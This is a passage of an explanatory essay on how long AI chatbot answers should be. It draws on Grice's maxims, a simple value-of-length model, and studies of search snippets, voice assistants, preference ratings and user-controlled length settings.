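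The hardest objection to answer is that users may have come to expect exhaustive replies. Dale and Reiter consider the possibility that Grice's maxims only approximate a more general principle, that listeners look for a reason when a speaker says something unexpected. If every chatbot answer runs to 300 words, a one-word answer would be surprising but a remark about containers would not, so the reader won't infer that the remark matters for safety.

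If so, long answers mislead less than Grice's examples suggest. But readers who have learned to ignore unimportant detail may also ignore a detail that the chatbot included for good reason, and they still have to read or skip the extra words. Users may also expect long answers they don't need, only because models already write that way. But if a user asks for an exhaustive reply, that is the purpose of the exchange, and the maxims require a long answer.

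### Scoring model answers by maxim

Some researchers have tried to use the maxims as a test. In 2024, Miehling and colleagues proposed adding two maxims, benevolence and transparency, for conversations between people and language models. In *Not What, But How* (2026), Pawar, Masud and colleagues applied Grice's four groups of maxims. They collected 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit communities connected with seven countries and had three fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B) answer each one.

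A language model then gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether each answer followed each group of maxims. For Quantity, an answer had to give adequate information without unnecessary details or omissions. For Manner, it had to be readable, brief and well structured. For Quality, the judge considered only whether the answer seemed genuine and reliable, without checking its facts. Gemma followed the maxims best overall.

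Pawar and colleagues also had two people check the judge's labels for 150 answers. The table shows how often each of them thought the label was correct:

| Maxim group | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

The judge was least reliable on relevance, where the first checker rejected about half of its labels. It did better on Quantity and Manner, the two groups that relate most directly to length, but the checkers still rejected between 16% and 29% of those labels. The checkers saw the judge's label before checking it, which may have made them more likely to agree. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the three models under test, although it wasn't shown which model had written each answer.

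A larger difficulty is that a single label for Quantity combines the two maxims. An answer fails if it leaves out something necessary or includes something unnecessary, so the score can't show whether a model writes too much or too little. "Yes." and the 113-word answer about rice could both fail. An audit of length would need a separate label for each fault and a statement of what each user wanted to know.

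### What OpenAI tells its models about length

Developers also write down how much they want their models to say. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, most of which consists of direct instructions to the model (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours in the first version, which appeared in May 2024.

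This is close to Grice's two maxims of Quantity. "Thorough" means not saying too little, and "efficient" means not saying too much. Like Grice, OpenAI doesn't say in that line how to balance the two, so raters who followed it could still disagree about the rice.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since, including in August 2026, and tests how well its models comply with it. It reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine every kind of behaviour the document covers, so a model could score well and still write too much. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", which suggests it thought the previous version wrote too many, though it gave no figures.

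## How the best length depends on the task

Grice's standard makes the right length depend on what the user is trying to do, but it doesn't give a number of words. A simple model can. Suppose an answer of $L$ words is worth

$$V(L)=a\left(1-e^{-L/b}\right)-cL$$

to its reader. Here $a$ is the total value of everything useful that an answer could contain, $b$ is a measure of how slowly that value arrives, and $c$ is the cost of reading a word. The first $b$ words deliver 63% of the value and the first $3b$ words deliver 95%. Each word adds less than the one before it, which is realistic if the writer puts the most useful material first.

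The writer should continue as long as the next word adds more than it costs to read. The value it adds is the slope of the first term, so the best length $L^*$ is the point where that slope equals $c$:

$$\frac{a}{b}\,e^{-L^*/b}=c\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad L^*=b\,\ln\frac{a}{bc}$$

If $a/b$ is no greater than $c$, even the first word isn't worth reading and the best length is zero.

Let $c=0.002$. A quick fact, such as the year a bridge opened, might have $a=1$ and $b=15$, which gives a best length of about 53 words. An explanation, such as why some bridges sway in the wind, might have $a=3$ and $b=150$, which gives about 345. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. The table shows what answers of different lengths are worth under them:

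| Words | Value for the quick fact | Value for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 53 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| 345 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| 600 | −0.20 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A rater who always picks the longer answer will choose 345 words over 53 for the quick fact and lose more than half the value. For the explanation, the same rule works up to 345 words but then fails, because the rater will choose 1,000 words over 345. Always picking the shorter answer is no better, since it favours a 10-word explanation over a 345-word one.

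A fixed length doesn't solve the problem either. If half of all requests are for the quick fact and half are for the explanation, the best single length is about 241 words. At that length, the explanation loses only 5% of its value, but the quick fact loses 40%.

The best length also depends on the writer. Suppose a wordy writer takes longer to get to the fact, so $b$ is 50 instead of 15. The best length rises to 115 words, because stopping at 53 would leave out too much, but the answer is now worth only 0.67. If readers prefer one model's answers at 115 words, this doesn't show that the question needs 115 words.

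### How much text people want around a fact

In *What Makes a Good Answer?* (2003), Lin, Quan and colleagues tested how much text people want with a simple fact. They used a question-answering system, which returns a fact instead of a list of web pages. The system drew its answers from an encyclopedia, and the researchers made sure every answer was correct. The 32 participants were students with strong backgrounds in computer science.

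The system could show the exact answer alone ("April 6-7, 1862" for the date of the Battle of Shiloh) or with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from. *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths* (Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe, 2008) reports that 53% of participants preferred the paragraph, 23% the document and 20% the sentence. Only one person preferred the exact answer alone.

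This is compatible with the idea that a quick fact needs few words, because participants used the extra text for purposes beyond the question, such as checking the answer. In one part of the study, they saw only the exact answer to each of 18 obscure questions and could ask for more text before accepting or rejecting it. Lin and colleagues labelled the source as trusted, biased or unknown, but kept the text the same. On average, participants needed less than a paragraph when the source was labelled as trusted and at least a paragraph otherwise. They accepted nearly 98% of answers labelled as trusted and about 90% of the others.

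Participants also used the text to answer related questions. In another part of the study, they had to complete eight tasks as quickly as possible. Some tasks had a single question, while others had three to five on the same topic, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name and the dates of her birth and death. On the longer tasks, participants who saw the whole document typed fewer than half as many questions as those who saw only exact answers, but they weren't significantly faster, presumably because reading took up the time they saved on typing.

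The participants wanted reassurance and background as well as the fact, so the model's $a$ was larger than the wording of the question suggests. Lin and colleagues' sample paragraph about Neil Armstrong has 46 words, which is close to the model's 53 only by coincidence, since the model's numbers are invented.

The system always showed the exact answer separately, and in the paragraph and document versions it highlighted the sentence that contained the answer, so someone who wanted only the date could ignore the rest. The study therefore supports adding a paragraph to a clear answer, but not making the reader search a paragraph for it. Many participants thought the single sentence added little. A sentence such as "he was born on March 14, 1879" takes longer to read than the date and doesn't help anyone check it.

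### Matching length to the request

In *What are you looking for?*, Cutrell and Guan (2007) compared informational web searches, where the user wants a fact such as the length of the Las Vegas monorail, with navigational searches, where the user wants a particular website's homepage. They varied the length of the snippets, the short extracts shown under each link, and tracked participants' eye movements.

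According to Kaisser and colleagues, the study had 22 participants and used six informational and six navigational searches, with snippets of one line, two to three lines, or six to seven lines. With the longest snippets, participants were on average 24 seconds faster in informational searches and 10 seconds slower in navigational ones. Eye tracking suggested that in navigational searches the extra text distracted people from the web address they needed.

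The researchers measured time, so a preference for long text can't explain the result. Averaging the two kinds of search can mislead. If both were equally common, the longest snippets would save about 7 seconds per search on average. A developer who looked only at that average would choose them for everyone and slow down navigational searches.

Kaisser and colleagues then asked whether people can tell in advance how long an answer should be. Three crowdworkers read each of 12,790 search queries and chose the most suitable kind and length of answer. They tended to choose short answers for queries about numbers and longer ones for queries seeking advice or general information. They mostly chose short answers for queries about people, but their most common choice for queries about organisations was a list, because many of those users were looking for a company and several companies could meet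 their need.

For the second experiment, the team selected queries on which all three crowdworkers had agreed about both kind and length. They found correct answers in Wikipedia for 146 queries and cut each to five lengths: a phrase (38 characters on average), a sentence (148), a paragraph (491), a section (1,574) and the full article. For the query "Who was the first person to scale K2?", the phrase was "Lino Lacedelli and Achille Compagnoni", while the paragraph added the date, the expedition's leader and the story of how oxygen reached the two climbers.

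Other crowdworkers rated each version from 0 to 10, with about ten ratings per version. The table shows how the rating changed, on average, with each step from phrase towards article:

| Length predicted in the first experiment | Change in rating per step |
|---|---|
| Phrase | −0.85 |
| Sentence | −0.55 |
| One or more paragraphs | +0.33 |
| Article | +0.86 |

An article is four steps longer than a phrase, so on these straight-line estimates it would score 3.4 points lower than the phrase for the first group of queries and 3.4 points higher for the last. No single rule about length could fit both groups. But a straight line can't show a peak in the middle, so these figures don't test the model's prediction that value rises and then falls.

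The crowdworkers didn't much mind an answer that was one step too long or too short. This fits the model, whose curves are fairly flat near the best length. For the quick fact, an answer of 40 or 70 words is worth 0.85, compared with 0.86 at 53 words. Kaisser and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Rose and others that found no effect of choosing two, three or four lines for a snippet. A developer can miss the best length slightly but needs to avoid large errors, such as giving a 345-word answer to a question best answered in 53.

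One limit of the experiment is that all three crowdworkers agreed on both kind and length for only 9% of the original queries. They all agreed on length for 18.5%, and each chose a different length for 25.2%. Another limit is that the instructions for the second experiment told crowdworkers to pay special attention to length, and none of them had asked the original questions. Their ratings may therefore reflect shared opinions about length more than what would have helped the original user.

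Still, those opinions seem to follow from the wording of the query. Kaisser and colleagues built a simple program that sorted queries into three length groups using only the words in each query, and it classified 78% of 286 test queries correctly. A modern language model can use much more than single words, so it should often be able to tell a request for a phrase from a request for an article.

### Small screens and spoken answers

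The best length also depends on the device. Sachse (2019), in *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search*, repeated the snippet test on a phone with 31 participants. One-line snippets gave people too little information in both navigational and informational searches. Five lines worked better than three in navigational searches but worse in informational ones, the reverse of what Cutrell and Guan had found on a desktop computer.

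The two results are hard to compare because a line on a phone holds fewer words. Phone users also have to scroll to reach results that don't fit on the first screen, and Sachse found that this strongly affected which results people looked at. With 31 people and 17 measurements, some differences may also be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a length that works on one screen may not work on another.

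Hearing a word at 150 words a minute takes two-thirds longer than reading it at 250. If $c$ rises in the same proportion, the model's best length falls from 53 words to 45 for the quick fact and from 345 to 269 for the explanation. The real value of $c$ is probably higher still, because a listener can't skim or look back.

Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022), in *Keep it Short*, tested spoken replies with 72 people, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant made eight common requests to a voice assistant and heard three versions of every reply. For the weather, the shortest was "sunny, 5 to -3 degrees". The keyword version put "Weather tomorrow" in front of it, and the third version gave the same information in a full sentence. The median reply lasted 1.1 seconds in the shortest style, 2.4 in keywords and 4.0 in full sentences. Participants then chose their favourite for each request:

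| Request | Shortest | Keywords | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Calendar | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| News | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| General knowledge | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Timer | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Music | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Reminder | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| Changing the screen's colour | 44% | 35% | 21% |

Participants preferred the shortest style only for changing the colour of the screen, where the assistant made the change without speaking. They could see that the request had worked, so a spoken confirmation added no information. For a timer, "Okay" leaves the user unsure whether the assistant heard ten minutes or two, and participants rated this reply as less helpful than "Timer, 10 minutes". Even for simple commands, a few extra words helped when they let the user catch a mistake.

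The keyword and full-sentence replies differ in length but give essentially the same information, so comparing them shows whether people like words that add nothing. For general knowledge, more than twice as many people preferred keywords as preferred full sentences, but for timers and reminders, participants rated the full sentence as slightly more helpful. This could be a bias towards human-sounding replies. It could also be because "I'll remind you to Get Cake at 5 pm" makes it clear that the assistant will act on the request, whereas "Get Cake, 5 pm" only repeats it.

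The best length can even change within one task. *Fit Matters* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Frummet and Elsweiler on people cooking with help from a conversational assistant. The cooks generally preferred replies of about a sentence, but wanted very brief directions when timing was critical, such as when heating something in oil. At those steps, the food could burn while the assistant was talking.

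Short spoken replies may work less well when the user doesn't yet know what to ask. The Yamamoto laboratory at the University of Hyogo ran a pilot study in which eight people searched by voice with ChatGPT, which gave either its usual long replies or brief ones. One topic was simple (where cinnamon comes from) and the other required comparison (how much alcohol people drink in different places). Participants then wrote summaries of what they had learned.

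The laboratory concluded that short replies were efficient for simple facts, while long ones helped people analyse a topic. In one example, a long first reply mentioned that drinking varies by age and sex, which a user who heard only the average wouldn't have learned, and the user then asked which age group drank most. This resembles how Lin and colleagues' participants used a document to answer related questions. But eight people are too few to establish a difference, and the researchers' scores for the summaries don't clearly support their conclusion. They planned to repeat the test with about 100 crowdworkers.

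### Twelve aspects of a useful answer

The model represents everything valuable about an answer as a single number, $a$. Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, divided that value into twelve aspects and checked which of them were associated with usefulness. Twelve participants each wrote 28 questions, most of them based on their own recent searches. Four of the 28 were factoid questions, which ask for a simple fact, and the others asked for things like instructions, causes, comparisons or advice.

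Each question received one answer from another participant and one from Google. The person who had asked it rated both answers for usefulness and for each aspect. The table shows the rank correlation between each aspect and usefulness:

| The answer… | Factoid questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| is relevant | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| is correct | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| is complete (covers every aspect of the question) | 0.52 | 0.65 |
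| is factual | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| is serendipitous (contains a welcome surprise) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| is coherent | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| is fair | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| is comprehensive (contains detailed information) | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| is original | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| is readable | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| is brief (contains nothing redundant) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| refers to other sources | −0.01 | 0.08 |

The two kinds of question differed most in how much comprehensiveness mattered. It had one of the strongest links with usefulness for instructions and advice, but for simple facts the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Answers that people found useful averaged 134 characters for factoid questions and 252 for the others. Both results fit the idea that explanations need more words than facts because they have more to convey.

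For questions that weren't about simple facts, comprehensive answers also tended to be rated as brief (correlation 0.34). "Brief" here meant free of redundancy, so participants seem to have distinguished length from verbosity.

The halo effect may have inflated these correlations, since the same person rated an answer's usefulness and all twelve aspects. The averages of 134 and 252 characters also don't show that longer answers would have been worse, because Google's extracts are short and there were few long answers to choose from. The factoid results come from only 96 answers.

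The people who wrote answers were also poor judges of how useful those answers would be. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.16 with the askers' ratings, too low to rule out chance. A writer who doesn't know why someone is asking can easily misjudge $a$, and people with the same question may want different amounts of detail.

### Where the search findings apply to AI answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether the best kind of AI answer depends on the task. Their 464 participants planned trips that were near or far, in either time or distance. Each participant saw either an abstract overview or concrete details, with or without images. The researchers expected details to suit near trips and overviews to suit far ones. Someone going to Paris tomorrow needs opening hours and prices, while someone thinking about next year is still deciding whether to go.

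The results agreed with this. Participants whose answer matched their trip felt more confident in their decisions, saw less risk, and found the information more useful and credible. Concrete answers took more mental effort to read, yet people planning near trips still had a better experience with them. In the model's terms, the benefit of the details outweighed the added effort for these participants. The study measured people's own impressions, so it doesn't show whether their plans were any better. Yang and colleagues varied how specific the answers were, and a specific answer isn't necessarily a long one.

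The older search experiments are most relevant to AI search summaries, the short answers that search engines now generate and show above their links. These summaries closely resemble the paragraph version in Lin and colleagues' study and can likewise save the reader from asking related questions. When the user wants a particular website, Cutrell and Guan's result suggests that a summary will only delay them.

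Lin and colleagues' finding about checking applies less well to answers written by language models. Their participants read the encyclopedia paragraph the answer came from, so the paragraph was evidence for the answer. When a language model writes a paragraph around its own answer, the paragraph may repeat any mistake in the answer. It helps the reader check the answer only if it quotes or links to a source.

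Lin et al. and Kaisser et al. also used only correct answers, so their studies did not test the risk that a longer answer is more likely to contain an error. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely right 90% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 67% of the time. A longer answer from a fallible model can therefore be less useful, even to a reader with plenty of time.

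The model needs a different curve for programming questions. A user who asks how to undo the last commit (saved change) in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, needs the single command `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. A warning to be careful if colleagues already have the commit is worth adding, but a history of Git isn't. This case is much like the quick fact. But if the user asks for a 40-line program, the first 20 lines are worth almost nothing, because the program won't run without the rest. The code should therefore be complete, and only the length of the explanation around it should vary.

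Deep-research tools, which search many web pages and then write a long report, raise the opposite difficulty. Few readers need every part of such a report. If headings let them find what they need while reading only a tenth of the words, the effort per word falls to a tenth, and the model's best length for the explanation doubles from 345 words to 691. The 691-word version is worth 2.83 to someone who can skim it but only 1.59 to someone who has to read it all, for whom the 345-word version would be worth 2.01.

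## How readers differ in the length they want

The best length also depends on the reader. In the model with value $a$ and reading effort $c$, the explanation of why bridges sway was best at 345 words. For an engineer who already knows two-thirds of it and so has less to gain, the best length falls to 181 words. For an enthusiast who finds each word half as much effort to read, it rises to 449. One person can also want different lengths at different times.

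### What the user wants from the next reply

When users are looking for information, they want the next reply to settle the question so they can stop or move on to something else. Users who want a conversation prefer a reply they can respond to, such as a question about their situation or an idea.

The length a reader wants depends on what they are trying to do, which can change within minutes. If someone with a recurring headache wants to look up possible causes, the reply should cover all the likely ones. If they want to work out what is causing theirs, the chatbot might only ask when the headaches started, since a page of causes would make that question easy to miss. After finding that three causes fit, the same person may want to talk them through, then partway through that discussion need just the name of a medicine. For this reason, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review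 of research on chatbots, recommends varying the length of replies with the stage of the conversation, though it found few studies of length.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, gave 24 people, mostly students, two chatbots built on GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other asked three, five or seven questions about the participant's situation before it answered. Some topics were ones that people had rated as well suited to a conversation, such as what to do when feeling lost in life. Others were poorly suited, such as what a newsstand is. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

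| Topic | Immediate answer | After 3 questions | After 5 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Not suited | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

The rise to 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations, and asking three or five questions did no better than asking none. Online workers who read the transcripts saw no benefit either. On the topics suited to conversation, they rated the seven-question version 3.89 for helpfulness and the immediate answers 3.96. The experiment varied the number of exchanges, not the length of each reply, so it can't show how many words people want.

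The participants' comments are better evidence that one person's preference can change with the situation. One participant preferred the immediate answer when in a rush, but the questions when seeking advice about a real situation. Another sometimes wanted a quick answer, but wanted questions when the situation was complex.

Long replies can get in the way of a conversation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed people while they discussed their own health questions with chatbots from Google. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and all ten answered its questions. In the second round, with 11 participants, a chatbot that tended to give long replies put its questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Only one participant answered any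 of them directly. Others hadn't always noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical.

Participants in the second round were more likely than those in the first to scan the replies for relevant parts instead of reading everything. Yet when asked about length, they tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. They may have been glad to pick out what they needed, or they may have liked an impression of thoroughness without using most of the text, and it isn't clear from the interviews which explanation is right. Participants also missed questions in the long replies that could have made the next answer more relevant, a drawback they didn't mention.

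In a final study with 130 people, Sayres and colleagues tested a chatbot that put the answer and the questions in separate columns. Participants found it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the two-column chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary one. For other health topics, conversation length didn't differ significantly. This makes sense if finding a cause depends on details that only the user can supply.

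### How strongly people reward length

PRISM, the public dataset that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, covers far more people. Its 1,396 participants lived in 35 countries and held a median of six conversations each. Each conversation was about the participant's values, a controversial issue or any topic they chose. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The 29,347 answers had a median length of only 57 words.

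Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with this regression:

$$R_{cj}=A_c+M_{cj}+P_{cj}+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{12}x_{12}+e_{cj}$$

Here $R_{cj}$ is the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$. $A_c$ covers everything the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and how generous the rater is. $M$ and $P$ adjust for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. Each $x$ is one of twelve features of the answer, $w$ is that feature's weight, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder.

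An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, other things being equal. Length was measured as the logarithm of the word count, so a standard deviation is a ratio, not a fixed number of words. The same increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt's meaning went with 3.69 more. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" went with 2.14 fewer. Length had the largest weight, but the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so most of the variation came from other sources.

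The weight on length was 1.68 points higher for controversial topics than for conversations with no set topic, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Both results fit the view that people reward longer answers for the information they contain, since a long prompt often gives the chatbot more to address and a controversial topic has several sides. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but no one checked whether those answers were more factual. Raters may also find answers to controversial questions hard to check and fall back on how thorough they look.

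These are associations, because no one edited the answers to change their length. The answers also came from late-2023 models, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. A preference for 80 words over 40 doesn't show that people would prefer 800 over 400.

### What people ask for and what they reward

Participants also wrote comments on their conversations, which Chen and colleagues searched for requests about length. At least once, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. The search missed about four in five of the requests that an independent reader would have counted, so the true shares are probably higher. The typical answer was 57 words, so it isn't surprising that more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones.

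People who asked for shorter answers more often tended to give length less weight in their ratings. For each participant, the researchers took the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. When this figure was one standard deviation higher, the weight on length was 0.78 points lower. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who always asked for shorter answers would have a weight 6.16 points below that of someone who never mentioned length. That difference is larger than the average weight of 5.56, though few participants were nearly that consistent. Requests in earlier conversations also predicted the weight in later ones, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

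The attribute a participant valued most among the seven surveyed, such as factuality, did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. In terms of the lens model, knowing which quality a person wants is not enough to know which cues they use to judge it. Two people who both care most about facts may disagree about whether a long answer looks more factual.

The one exception came when Chen and colleagues used the raw importance ratings instead of each person's relative priorities. The raw ratings did help to predict how much weight people gave to length, mainly because people who cared more that answers reflect their values rewarded length less. The researchers hadn't anticipated this pattern, so it needs confirmation.

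### Why six conversations are too few

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on length varies between people. Because some people use more of the rating scale than others, they measured it in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. The average weight was then 0.23, and we can write the weight for person $i$ in conversation $c$ as

$$w_{ic}=0.23+u_i+v_{ic}.$$

The term $u_i$ is the person's lasting difference from the average, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The term $v_{ic}$ is specific to one conversation and has the same standard deviation, so the occasion matters about as much as the person. If both follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers overall, and shorter answers have the advantage in about 17% of conversations.

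Although people differ in the length they want, a developer can't easily tell what any one person wants. The few answers in a conversation also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, so an estimate of the weight that person puts on length is mostly noise. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weight from each half, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. In simulated data with real differences of 0.17 between people, the correlation was still only 0.04.

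The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between people. If half of a typical history, about three conversations, gives a reliability of 0.044, as in the simulation, then $n$ times as many give

$$\rho_n=\frac{0.044\,n}{1+0.044\,(n-1)}.$$

Six conversations give a reliability of 0.08. Reaching even 0.5 would take about 65.

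Information about each person did little to improve predictions of which of two answers they would rate higher. A formula with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. Adding weights learned from a person's other conversations didn't help, and adding the requests in their comments raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible formula without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

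The evidence that the differences are lasting also depends on the statistical method. A method that makes fewer assumptions gave a range for length wide enough to include the possibility of no lasting differences.

### One reward model for two groups

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it. Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, and they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with these scores:

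| Answer | Users who want short answers | Users who want long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2 | −2 |
| 200 words | 1 | 1 |
| 600 words | −2 | 2 |

Users who want short answers pick a 200-word answer over a 50-word one 27% of the time, while users who want long answers do so 95% of the time. In the pooled data, the 200-word answer therefore wins 61% of its comparisons with the 50-word answer. It also wins 61% against the 600-word answer, and the 50-word and 600-word answers tie. The reward model can fit these choices exactly by scoring the 200-word answer 0.45 higher than the other two.

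Developers then train a language model that starts out writing all three lengths equally often. In the exact solution with $\beta=0.1$, it writes 200 words 98% of the time. Yet every user would pick their favourite length over the 200-word answer 73% of the time. The developers can't detect this by checking the reward model against the pooled choices, because the reward model fits those choices perfectly. The result is the same if both groups are the same people, in a hurry half the time and at leisure the other half.

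Participants in PRISM were less divided than this, since most of them favored longer answers at least slightly. Readers might disagree more at the lengths current models write, because more of them would find the answers too long, but the PRISM data can't show whether they do.

Developers could instead give the reward model a description of the user. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER*, using six models and invented user profiles. Each full profile had about 200 statements on the user's values and four on style, including whether they wanted verbose or concise answers. Without a profile, most of the models favoured verbose answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. With the full profile, even the best model was less than 75% accurate at picking the answer that suited the user.

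Accuracy was above 99% when the profile had only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers kept only examples that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions. Still, the gap suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant wish among many others.

### Expertise and need for cognition

Developers may also find it hard to guess the right length from a user's expertise, because novices could want more words or fewer. They need terms explained and steps spelled out, but they also find it harder to pick out the main point of a long text.

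*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a comparison in which novices liked answers adapted to their expertise, partly because these gave more context and explanation, but only four people took part. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies from an AI tutor. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the researchers controlled for length. The students with the hardest problems may have received the longest replies, so length may not have caused the confusion.

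Panigrahi and August (2026) point out in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* that even a professor may want a simple definition of a term in their own field. They gave 16 people, mostly from research and technical backgrounds, a slider with five levels of complexity for exploring unfamiliar scientific topics. When participants lowered the level, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text.

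Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to be a useful guide. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with AI to their formula, its accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points. Someone can know chatbots well and still be a novice in the subject they ask about, so this doesn't rule out an effect of subject knowledge.

Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking "need for cognition". People who have more of it might prefer longer answers because they find reading less effortful, like the enthusiast who wanted 449 words about bridges. But they might also dislike padding more, since it gives them nothing to think about. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Cacioppo and Petty's 1982 work on the trait to support their claim that the help people want depends on their personality. They tested simulated users, not people, so a link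 between the trait and answer length remains a guess.

### Letting users set the length

The obvious remedy is to let users choose. In Panigrahi and August's study, 13 of the 16 participants appreciated the slider. Seven typed the level they wanted into their prompts, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider, so being offered control wasn't the only reason participants wanted it.

In the two-group example, the right setting would raise a user's score from 1 to 2, but the wrong one would lower it to −2. If a setting is right with probability $p$, the average score is

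$$2p-2(1-p)=4p-2,$$

which is better than the 200-word compromise only if $p$ is above 0.75. Someone who wants short answers two-thirds of the time and long ones the rest would average 0.67 with a permanent "short" setting, compared with 1 for the compromise. A control on each answer avoids this problem, at the cost of a little effort each time.

Users may also be wrong about what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences about help with emails with their actual choices. The correlation was 0.11 among people comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those who weren't. Asking people directly about length may work better than these figures suggest, because the study wasn't about length and, in PRISM, people's requests about length matched their ratings.

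The model also has to follow the setting. Li and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulated users based on characters from two television comedies. Some settings were hard to follow even when the researchers told the models which ones the user wanted. When a model had selected the right setting, its replies met the standard 60% of the time for the five hardest settings, including "Terse", and 95% of the time for the other 25. Models told to be terse kept saying more than the setting allowed. Another language model judged the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

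A model can also change the length of an answer without changing its content much. Panigrahi and August had models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity. DeepSeek-V3.1 made the text longer at every step for 99% of the questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at adjusting jargon, did so consistently for only 46%, and the amount of information changed consistently for 33%. A user who raises the complexity level to get more detail may get a longer answer with little more information.

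A fixed word limit is a cruder way to shorten answers. According to *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), methods for reducing verbosity shortened answers by 62% in programming and 48% in science, but a fixed word budget could slightly lengthen answers to elementary mathematics problems, which were already concise. A setting for "shorter than usual for this question" would avoid lengthening them.

Another option is to show a short reply and let the user open the full answer. Sayres and colleagues tried a version of this in their third round of interviews, with 12 people. The chatbot showed its questions and a button summarising the answer, which participants could click to read the rest. All of them preferred the version with the answer already open, and some hadn't realised they could click the button.

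## Whether preferred answers are more useful

Users who can set the length of an answer will get answers they like, but these may not be the ones that help them most. Raters usually choose between two answers before anyone has used either, and the one that looks more complete may not work, as in the example of the radiator instructions. To learn whether preferred answers are more useful, researchers have to measure what people do after reading them.

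### Measuring usefulness

The simplest measure of usefulness is the share of questions people get right after reading the answers. A rater may like a clear and thorough answer that is wrong, and people who trust it may do worse than they would have alone.

Accuracy depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right, so researchers also measure discrimination, which is how well people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People state their confidence in each answer, and the researchers calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability, called the AUC, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who is always more confident in the right answers.

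Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration, which means that answers people hold with 70% confidence turn out to be right about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a reader is 60% confident in each of 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 40% confident in each of another 50, of which 20 are right. The calibration error is zero and the AUC is 0.60, counting ties as half. If longer explanations make the reader 20 points more confident in every answer, the AUC stays at 0.60 but the calibration error rises to 20 points. The reader may like the longer explanations because they leave less doubt, but they don't make the reader any better at spotting mistakes.

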